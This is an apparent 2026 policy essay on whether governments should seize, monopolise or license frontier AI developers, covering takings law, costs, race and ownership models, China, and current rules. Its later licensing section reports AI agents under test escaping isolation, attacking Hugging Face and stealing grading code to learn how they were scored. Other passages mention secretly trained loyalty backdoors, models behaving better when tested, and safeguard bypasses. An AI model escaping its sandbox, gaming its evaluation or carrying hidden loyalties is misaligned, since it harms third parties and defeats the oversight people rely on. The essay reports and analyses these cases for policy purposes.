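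The government hurt Anthropic without getting Claude on the terms it wanted. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the label, and it feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. The Pentagon did not urgently need Anthropic to agree, because other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms, at least for unclassified work. Despite the dispute, by April the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

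### Seizure by law

A president would almost certainly need Congress to authorise taking ownership of an AI developer. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute gave him that power, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to include it in a labour law. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was illegal, and the owners got their mills back.

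In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its will. A president who seized an AI developer today would have to explain why Congress had let the requisition power lapse in 1953.

One narrow power of seizure is still in force. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders for "articles or materials". Lawyers would argue over whether a model counts as an article and a data centre as a plant. Even if the government won, it would take possession of the plant but would not own the company.

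Congress could pass a law to take over a developer, but the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can also be property under the clause, so the clause would probably protect model weights and secret training methods.

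The government would also have to pay for the business. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner was owed compensation for the value of its customers as well as its machines. If the government took over Anthropic, it would likewise have to pay for the company's expected profits, which account for most of its market value.

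Taking only a copy of the weights would probably be much cheaper than taking over the company, because compensation depends on what the owner loses, and Anthropic would still have the original and its commercial customers. But the copy would soon be outdated, and the government would have nobody to train the next model.

A ban might cost even less. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas outlaw brewing without paying the brewers, although their breweries lost most of their value. A law that halted frontier AI for safety reasons might survive on similar grounds. If Congress banned private development so that the government could do the work itself, courts would be more likely to treat the law as a taking.

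The 1946 Act avoided most of this trouble because the government already owned nearly everything important, and the compensation clauses mainly concerned patents and ore. France's nationalisations in 1982 are closer to the AI case because they involved working businesses with shareholders. A new Socialist government took over several large industrial companies and dozens of banks. The Constitutional Council blocked the first version of the law because it undervalued the shares, and the government had to pay more. A later government began selling the companies in 1986.

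### The price

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November 2026, and OpenAI's most recent funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. US GDP is about $32 trillion a year.

| What the government pays for | Cost | Share of one year's US output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost | $2 billion | 0.9% (1945) |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | 4.7% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $2.75 trillion | 8.6% |
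| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet | about $8.4 trillion | 26% |

The last row uses Alphabet's and Meta's values in early 2026, roughly $4 trillion and $1.6 trillion. These overstate the cost of acquiring their AI work, but nobody knows what the AI divisions would be worth on their own. The figure for Anthropic may be too low. Every 10% rise in its share price would add $150 billion, and buyers of listed companies often pay about 30% above the market price, which would bring Anthropic's price to $1.95 trillion. The founders' special voting share would also be hard to price.

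The cost of buying Anthropic is hard to compare directly with that of the Manhattan Project. The project used up labour, steel and electricity that the country could have used for something else. Buying Anthropic would mostly move money from taxpayers and lenders to shareholders, and the government would own a valuable company afterwards. But the government would still have to raise the money, and if it borrowed $1.5 trillion at 4.5%, it would pay about $68 billion a year in interest.

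Delay has raised the price of taking over Anthropic. The company was worth $380 billion when Hegseth threatened it, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Nine months later its value had roughly quadrupled, though part of the increase was new money from investors.

### Staff, shares and running costs

Many employees might leave after a takeover. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. Employees of a nationalised Anthropic could go to OpenAI or Google. If the government took over those companies too, some employees would go abroad or leave the field.

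Anthropic's employees may be especially hard to keep. The company told the court that dropping its limits on military use would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Ordinary federal salaries are also capped at a little below $200,000, while senior AI researchers can earn millions. The government could avoid the pay limit by hiring a contractor to run the company, as it does at its nuclear laboratories. It would have more trouble with foreign researchers, who normally cannot get American security clearances.

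How an announcement affected the share price would depend on what investors expected the government to pay. The price might hardly move if they trusted it to pay the full market value, but would fall sharply if they expected years of litigation. When the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, their shares lost more than 80% of their value in a day. However, both companies were in serious trouble, and the government did not offer to buy out the shareholders. When courts set compensation for a taking, they generally ignore price changes caused by the takeover plan itself, so officials could not lawfully frighten investors and then pay the lower price. Shares in other developers would probably fall too, because investors would wonder which company was next.

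A state owner would also have to keep paying for compute. In late 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $160 billion by late 2027, or 0.5% of national output, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Customers now cover part of the cost, but taxpayers would have to cover all of it if the government closed the commercial business to concentrate on security.

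### Control without ownership

In 2024 some AI governance researchers predicted that the government would rarely need to buy a developer. They expected it to add controls as its security worries grew, an approach they called soft nationalisation. Officials might put inspectors inside companies, require approval for large training runs, restrict who could be a customer or demand seats on boards. Full ownership would be a last resort, because it would cost too much, meet fierce legal resistance and weaken the competition that had helped put American companies ahead.

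Events since then mostly support this prediction. The government has bought shares in technology companies outside frontier AI, such as the chipmaker Intel, but it has not taken over a frontier developer. Instead, it has persuaded developers to pause cryptography research, reportedly stopped the release of several models, and used procurement law against Anthropic.

Government control has not grown steadily, however. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training and safety tests. His administration rescinded the export controls on model weights four months later. The same researchers expected the government not to slow American AI without an international agreement that included China, but officials requested the cryptography pause without such an agreement.

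They also thought that some combination of these powers would meet the government's security needs in nearly every case. So far the powers have worked best on willing companies. Anthropic joined the cryptography pause when the government asked, but it refused to give up two contract terms despite an ultimatum, a federal ban and a blacklisting. The Pentagon could manage without Claude because it had other suppliers. If only one developer had had the model the Pentagon needed, officials would have had to compromise, test the Defense Production Act in court or ask Congress to authorize a takeover.

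The prediction is also hard to disprove, because almost any intervention short of a purchase counts as soft nationalisation. Residual control is a stricter test. None of the measures of 2025 and 2026 would clearly give a federal official the right to stop a training run if the half-trained model was behaving suspiciously. Officials could ask the company to stop, but it could refuse.

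## A state monopoly on frontier AI

Under a state monopoly, officials could stop a training run because the government would own it. To create the monopoly, Congress would have to set up a public project to build frontier models and forbid everyone else to train a model above some threshold. Most proposals describe the project in far more detail than the ban, but without the ban the government would be one more developer.

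### One project and a ban on the rest

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the most detailed plan in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, but takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts legal power over what the project trains and how it uses the results internally. Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, hers could forbid a training run.

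The project's engineers would need the board's permission before and after pretraining, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Each time they would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

Staff could also stop a run between these checkpoints. If a junior researcher thought a half-trained model was behaving suspiciously, she could tell a designated officer, who would halt the run at once. The officer would have no contact with the model, so it could not manipulate him. Within about an hour, she would send her reasons to the project's auditors and to a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. If they found the threat credible, they would refer it to the board and a senior government official within several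 more hours, and the run would resume only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A saboteur could abuse the right to halt runs, so longer pauses would need senior approval. The president could also order a halt.

This would correct one fault of the Atomic Energy Commission, which in 1956 could approve the Detroit reactor despite its safety experts' doubts. But the president would choose the board and might be able to remove its members. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the existing body with the most similar powers. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, who said the dismissal was without cause. A president in a hurry could dismiss a cautious board member in the same way.

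The pressure to hurry would be strong, because nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause and should prepare to do so.

She mentions that the president might impose the ban by using the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a more direct method, which is to limit the computation anyone may use and enforce the limits by law and by security features in the chips. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, wants these limits to stop anyone from building smarter-than-human AI, but a government could use them to reserve the work for itself.

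Any fixed limit on training compute would soon be out of date. Suppose a government banned private training runs above 10^26 operations, the level at which the Biden administration required developers to report them. If training efficiency kept improving at its recent pace, the government would have to lower the limit to about 1.6 × 10^24 within four years to keep the same capabilities out of private hands. The ban would at first restrict a handful of giant companies, then gradually extend to start-ups and universities.

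### Forecasts and demands

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that within a few years the US government would take the lead and the top developers would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). The same year a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions as of May 2026, found no merger and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he could still be right.

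Aschenbrenner wanted the state to win a race, but those who called for nationalisation in 2026 were more worried about who owns AI. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the companies' research into national laboratories and running their computing like a public water or electricity utility. The condition in the title is far from met, since investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion three months later. Their plan would not create a monopoly, since they say employees who dislike civil service pay can join whatever private developers remain.

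The journalist Spencer Ackerman sets no such condition. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout. He answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The Act no longer lets the president seize property, and the Constitution requires compensation, so Congress could not carry out his plan with an ordinary law.

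In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of government ownership, including "soft" nationalisation through shareholdings, and prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to every industry. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought thinks a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls the overall question very unclear.

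### A model of the race

Companies that race each other may neglect safety, and a state monopoly would end the race between American companies. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this worry into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

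A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

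s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. The table uses µ = 1 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five | 80% | 83% |
| Two | 50% | 67% |
| One | 0% | 0% |

The last row does not come from the formula, which assumes a rival. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it gains nothing by cutting precautions.

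The model assumes that full precautions always work, but in reality some risk would remain. It also leaves out some effects of competition. Forethought points out that groups inside a single project could still race each other, and that rival companies sometimes compete to look safer by publishing safety research or finding faults in each other's products. Government rules could also slow a race between companies without merging them.

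A foreign rival changes the result much more, because an American law cannot merge a Chinese developer into an American project. With five American teams and one Chinese team, the formula gives a risk of 83%. Merging the American teams leaves two teams and lowers the risk to 50%, which is still terrible.

Even that improvement could disappear if the merger made the two sides more hostile. The risk depends on e multiplied by n, so cutting the number of teams from six to two offsets at most a threefold rise in enmity. If the six companies regard each other as ordinary business rivals, with e at one third, the risk is 50%. If a government project turned the contest into one between two states, with e = 1, the risk would still be 50%. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high under a US national project and moderate under private development.

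The risk also depends on the size of the lead. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, up to full safety. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 means a 20% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 means an 80% risk. A monopoly would therefore lower the risk if it put the United States further ahead, and raise it if it provoked China into catching up. Forethought thinks China would probably speed up in response, but is unsure which effect would be larger.

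In the model, accurate intelligence makes a leader safer if it reveals a large lead and more reckless if it reveals a small one, and on average it increases the danger. This complicates Hastings-Woodhouse's recommendation for a separate office to track Chinese progress accurately. She recommends it because several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that they had hurried out of an exaggerated fear of German and Soviet progress.

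### A model of ownership

A project without rivals could still be careless if its managers gained nothing from care. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, study how ownership affects managers' incentive to take care. They consider a government-funded service, such as a prison, whose contract can specify only some aspects of quality. The manager can put effort x into cutting costs, which saves c(x) but reduces quality by b(x) without breaking the contract. He can also put effort y into improving quality, which is worth β(y) after subtracting the cost of the improvement.

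If the manager owns the prison, he can cut costs without permission and keep all the savings. To get paid for better quality, he has to bargain with the government, and they split the gain equally. If the government owns the prison, the manager needs its permission for both kinds of change. The government could also replace him and still carry out part of his idea, so only a fraction λ of the gain depends on him, and he gets half of that.

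A manager adds effort until the last dollar's worth earns him exactly one dollar. In the conditions below, c′, b′ and β′ are the savings, harm and improvement produced by one more dollar of effort.

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The private owner ignores the harm to quality, so he cuts costs too far. The public manager takes that harm into account but keeps so little of any gain that he does too little of everything.

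For a numerical example, let c = 12√x, b = x, β = 12√y and λ = 2/3, with all amounts in millions of dollars:

| | Best for society | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Effort spent on cutting costs | 9 | 36 | 2.25 |
| Costs saved | 36 | 72 | 18 |
| Harm to quality | 9 | 36 | 2.25 |
| Effort spent on improving quality | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| Value of the improvement | 72 | 36 | 24 |
| **Total benefit to society** | **54** | **27** | **33.5** |

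Public ownership comes out ahead here because the private owner's cost cutting has no net value to society. It saves $72 million, but it uses up $36 million of effort and does $36 million of harm. If the same effort on quality produced twice as much value, the totals would be $108 million under private ownership and $93.5 million under public ownership, because the private owner's stronger interest in new ideas would outweigh the damage from his cuts.

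Safety work at an AI developer includes both kinds of effort. A company that is late with a product can test it for two weeks instead of four, or assign fewer engineers to watch for misuse. This saves money and may not break any contract, and much of any resulting harm would fall on people who are not its customers. That incentive to cut precautions supports public ownership. But researchers also need to invent better ways of making AI safe, and if the model is right, private owners have more reason to do that. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the problem is that developers skip precautions that work or that nobody has yet invented good enough ones. If convincing safety cases are still impossible for very advanced AI systems, as Hastings-Woodhouse believes, invention matters a great deal and the argument for public ownership is weaker.

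Competition changes the result where customers can judge quality. Hart and colleagues think competition would work well for schools but less well for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has saved money on their care. AI is more like a hospital in this respect. A customer soon notices if a model writes bad software, but has no way of knowing whether the developer skipped a test of the model's ability to help someone make biological weapons.

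The same article favours private companies for weapons production, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and new designs are very valuable. It favours public control of the armed forces and nuclear weapons, because a private owner could withhold them in an emergency and demand a huge payment. The government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but with a private owner it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. An AI developer designs a new product, like a weapons maker, and also controls its use, like an army. The comparison with an army becomes stronger as a country's defence depends more on one company's model, but at present the Pentagon can choose between several suppliers.

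Hart and colleagues first assume that the government wants what is best for society. They then consider politicians who take bribes and so privatise too much, and politicians who reward supporters with jobs and so privatise too little. They mention the danger of military coups, but their model does not include an elected government that uses a public service against its opponents.

### Theft and mistakes

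A single project would give thieves fewer targets. Suppose five companies have equally good models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 41%, so a single project would be safer than the five together if its own risk were below that.

The government could also protect the five companies better without merging them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that developers may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights without government help. If that help cut each company's risk of theft to 2%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 10%. A merger would be justified on these grounds only if the single project's risk were lower than that.

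One project would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expects foreign states to attack it harder and sooner, perhaps before its defences are ready. Merging companies does not reduce the number of employees or buildings to protect, and a very large project might have more of both. Authorised insiders such as Klaus Fuchs did the worst damage to the Manhattan Project, and an insider at a merged AI project might have access to several companies' methods. Forethought concludes that centralising is more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which is skilled enough to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to. That seems right, so a monopoly would help more against terrorists than in a race with China.

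A monopoly could also fail by choosing the wrong method. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to safety, because nobody knows which will work. This would help, but the same leaders would control every team's budget. If they rejected a researcher's idea, the researcher could not take it to a competitor.

### Faster or slower

Thierer argues that officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and that this would replace the market's constant trial and error. Forethought also expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and less inventive.

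Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that pooling American computing power in one organisation would by itself allow training runs to reach a given size about a year sooner. With heavy government investment as well, a run of the size expected by the end of the decade could take place by the end of 2027, with yearly spending below NASA's during Apollo as a share of national output.

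Both sides could be right. Pooling computers gives a project one large gain, while losing competing ideas would slow it a little every year. A monopoly might therefore move faster at first and more slowly later. If powerful AI is only two or three years away, the early gain could matter more.

A single project could hardly be built for both speed and caution. Aschenbrenner wanted one that would stay ahead of China. Hastings-Woodhouse, who neither supports nor opposes a single project, accepts that her safety rules would delay AGI. Each checkpoint takes time, and officials who had justified the monopoly as a way to beat China would find it hard to explain a long pause.

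### Private power and state power

Ackerman regards ownership of AI as a question of sovereignty, which the people must win from a few unelected owners. Aguirre warns that a handful of giant companies could absorb much of the economy and then take over governments, or be taken over by them. These fears are reasonable. For example, the public did not choose Anthropic's founders, who can outvote the company's other shareholders on most matters.

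Public ownership would give voters some influence. Schneier and Sanders expect that a public developer, supervised by Congress, could make its models open and transparent, refuse advertising, and train only on properly licensed data. But openness is hard to combine with the security that others want from a monopoly, because a project that publishes its weights cannot also keep them from China. If it guarded them closely instead, it would probably be as secret as the Atomic Energy Commission was.

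A state monopoly might not reduce the concentration of power, and Forethought argues that it would make power more concentrated in several ways. No other American developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would face no competitive pressure to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI than the people inside. And the project would be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be.

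An official could have engineers secretly train the project's model to obey him above everyone else. If several companies had models of similar strength, their researchers could examine each other's products and would gain by revealing a hidden loyalty. Under a monopoly, only the project's own auditors would be likely to find it. Such a model could be very useful in a coup, because soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse illegal orders, but AI that had taken over their work might not. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a plan for responding to a coup attempt by people inside the project.

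Congress could try to limit the danger by forbidding the project to lobby or buy media companies, making it publish more about its models, and letting many private companies adapt those models and compete to sell them. Forethought supports measures like these but considers them weaker than real competition, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and a government could drop them.

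A government might also use its AI against its own citizens without any coup. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans because it owned the model. Under a state monopoly, no company could refuse, and the public would depend on Congress, the courts and the consciences of the project's staff for protection. Private ownership is a limited protection, because other leading developers reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Still, the government had to argue its case in public and in two courts, which it would not have needed to do if it had its own model.

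The risk of concentrated power is a stronger argument against a state monopoly than for one. Private owners already have too little supervision, but there are several of them and the government can regulate them all. A monopoly would give the most capable AI to the government, which already controls the army and the police. The case for a state monopoly would be stronger if one company moved so far ahead that it had no real rivals, because the choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one, and voters can at least remove a government.

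### China's private developers

China's leading AI developers are mostly private or partly private companies that compete fiercely with each other, according to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in mid-2026. The government steers them by requiring them to register their models, deciding who gets state-funded computing power, buying their products, and pairing them with state-owned companies. The article disputes the assumption, common among Americans who want a national project, that China already has one.

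China could seize an AI developer much more easily than the United States. The Cairo Review argues that China has held back because its leaders want AI used throughout the economy and know that a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work. They also have less need to own companies that already follow official guidance. They might change their minds if an important developer resisted them, if AI caused a disaster or serious unrest, if war threatened over Taiwan, or if an American developer made a dangerous breakthrough while China still relied on private firms. Even then, they would probably start with stricter licences and direct orders.

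So the United States does not need a monopoly to match a Chinese one. But an American national project might push China to create its own, since each government tends to see the other's closer ties with AI companies as preparation for conflict.

The race model's result also changes if China has several developers. With five American teams and three Chinese ones, at µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 88%. An American merger would leave four teams in total and lower the risk to 75%, a much smaller improvement than with a single Chinese rival. If China merged its teams too, the risk would fall to 50%, provided that the two governments were no more hostile to each other than the companies had been. They would probably be more hostile if each had set up its project to defeat the other.

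Many Chinese developers also publish their weights. An American monopoly could stop American companies from training frontier models, but their former customers could download Chinese ones. The Cairo Review describes this effect as already happening on a small scale. When Washington restricts access to an American model without a clear explanation, foreign governments and businesses have more reason to choose Chinese models that nobody can switch off. To protect its monopoly at home, the United States would have to ban these models too, and it could not enforce the ban abroad.

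China's choice is some evidence that even a very powerful state expects to make faster progress with private companies than with a monopoly, but it is not evidence that private ownership protects citizens. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing would expect its developers to co-operate with the state's military priorities and would not allow them a veto like the one Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's ownership of its model mattered because the company could also take the government to court and win.

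## Licensed private development of frontier AI

Under licensing, companies would still own their models and could sue the government, but they would need a permit to train or release a frontier model. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires such a permit by law. Existing laws mostly make developers disclose what they are doing. Even so, in June the US government used export controls to force two frontier models off the market.

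### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What a developer must do | Who can block a model under it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Nobody | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Nobody | Disclosure |
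| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Nobody | Disclosure and audit |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | Notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, secure the weights, report incidents | The Commission, after the developer has put the model on sale | Safety regulation without a permit |
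| Federal order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Nobody | Voluntary review |
| Accord of September 2026 | Nothing enforceable | Nobody | Voluntary promise |

California's law is slightly stronger than a pure disclosure requirement, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic spends on computing in about 13 minutes. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of serious harm. This ban would have been close to a licence condition, but the final version dropped it.

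The EU's rules are the strictest of the six. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the developer needs no approval before it starts selling the model.

Congress might temporarily override certain state AI laws. A bipartisan draft would do so and create a federal framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

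### Federal control without a licensing law

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to set a classified threshold for models' hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to a model above the threshold for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The Washington Times (2026), however, describes the draft's screening as voluntary.

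A week later Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, but still had not told Anthropic why it had imposed them (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

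OpenAI had a similar experience. At the government's request, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials had to approve each partner's access, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The article also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

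The White House finished its testing framework in August but showed it only to companies. Five Democratic senators asked what standards it used and what had justified the restrictions on Anthropic. In October the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description seems fair, because officials can in practice hold back a product. But they have published no test and set no clear deadline for a decision, and a licensing statute would restrict them as well as the companies.

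On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary AI safety accord. The companies promised to set up internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It includes no penalty, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but nobody has set a date for finishing an audit (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

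Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

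In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack, and believed it had isolated them. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. That month five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieved private grading code.

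OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that its inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI also faces a class action, whose plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, while executives pressed for faster testing.

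A licence to release models would probably have made no difference, because the agents attacked during an internal test. The 30-day federal review has the same gap, because it takes place just before a developer shares a model with outsiders. If a licence had also covered internal testing, inspectors could have checked the test's isolation before OpenAI let more than a thousand agents practise hacking, and worried employees could have called the regulator. The inspectors might have missed the weakness, as OpenAI did, but after the attack the regulator could have stopped similar tests until it accepted OpenAI's explanation, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with rockets.

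SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A licence should require reports of near misses, because they are the best available evidence about accidents that have not yet happened.

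### Which projects need a licence

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act exempted research equipment too small to make enough material for a bomb. Compute thresholds for AI are based on a similar idea. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's strictest rules normally apply above 10^25. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, so a regulator can act early. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and any fixed threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient.

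A capability threshold measures the danger more directly, but a developer can test a model only after at least partly training it. The NSA's threshold is also secret. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, but an honest company also can't tell in advance whether its model will cross it.

California and New York impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold spares small companies, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model any safer. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell.

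The best design would probably use compute to decide who must apply for a license and capability tests to decide what conditions to impose. Revenue could determine the fee.

### What the applicant must show

A launch company must show that expected public casualties are no more than 0.0001 per flight. It can estimate that number from past failures and the physics of falling debris, but an AI developer has no comparable method.

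Suppose a developer gives an agent 10,000 test tasks and it never tries to break into another computer. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the agent ten million tasks a day, it could attempt up to 3,000 break-ins a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need about 30 million tests with no attempted break-in. Even those would prove little if the model could recognise a test and behave better during it.

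The obvious alternative is expert judgement, such as METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

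The outcome would therefore have depended on the burden of proof: Anthropic would have passed if the regulator only had to judge the risk low, but failed if the company had to prove that its models were not misaligned. The argument that a model is too weak to do much harm also becomes less convincing as models improve. A regulator that insisted on proof might soon have to refuse every application, which would halt development. A regulator that accepted "reasonable assurance", the standard for early reactors, could approve almost anything, as the Atomic Energy Commission showed when it approved a reactor near Detroit.

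Nuclear regulators found a partial way round this problem by keeping reactors away from people. In 1950 the Commission's safety experts could not calculate the chance of a serious accident, so they used a rule of thumb for how far away the public should live:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

Early safety rules required ten miles between the public and a reactor producing a million kilowatts of heat, to limit the harm from an accident. Later reactors could stand closer to towns because they had strong containment buildings. Launch companies fly rockets over the sea to keep accidents away from people.

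A developer can likewise keep a new model on computers with no outside connection and no useful passwords. Inspectors can test this isolation by trying to break out of it, which is easier than determining the model's goals. The attack on Hugging Face shows that isolation can fail, but engineers can find the flaw and fix it. Isolation is much less useful after release, because the model then has users, and can reach computers, in many places.

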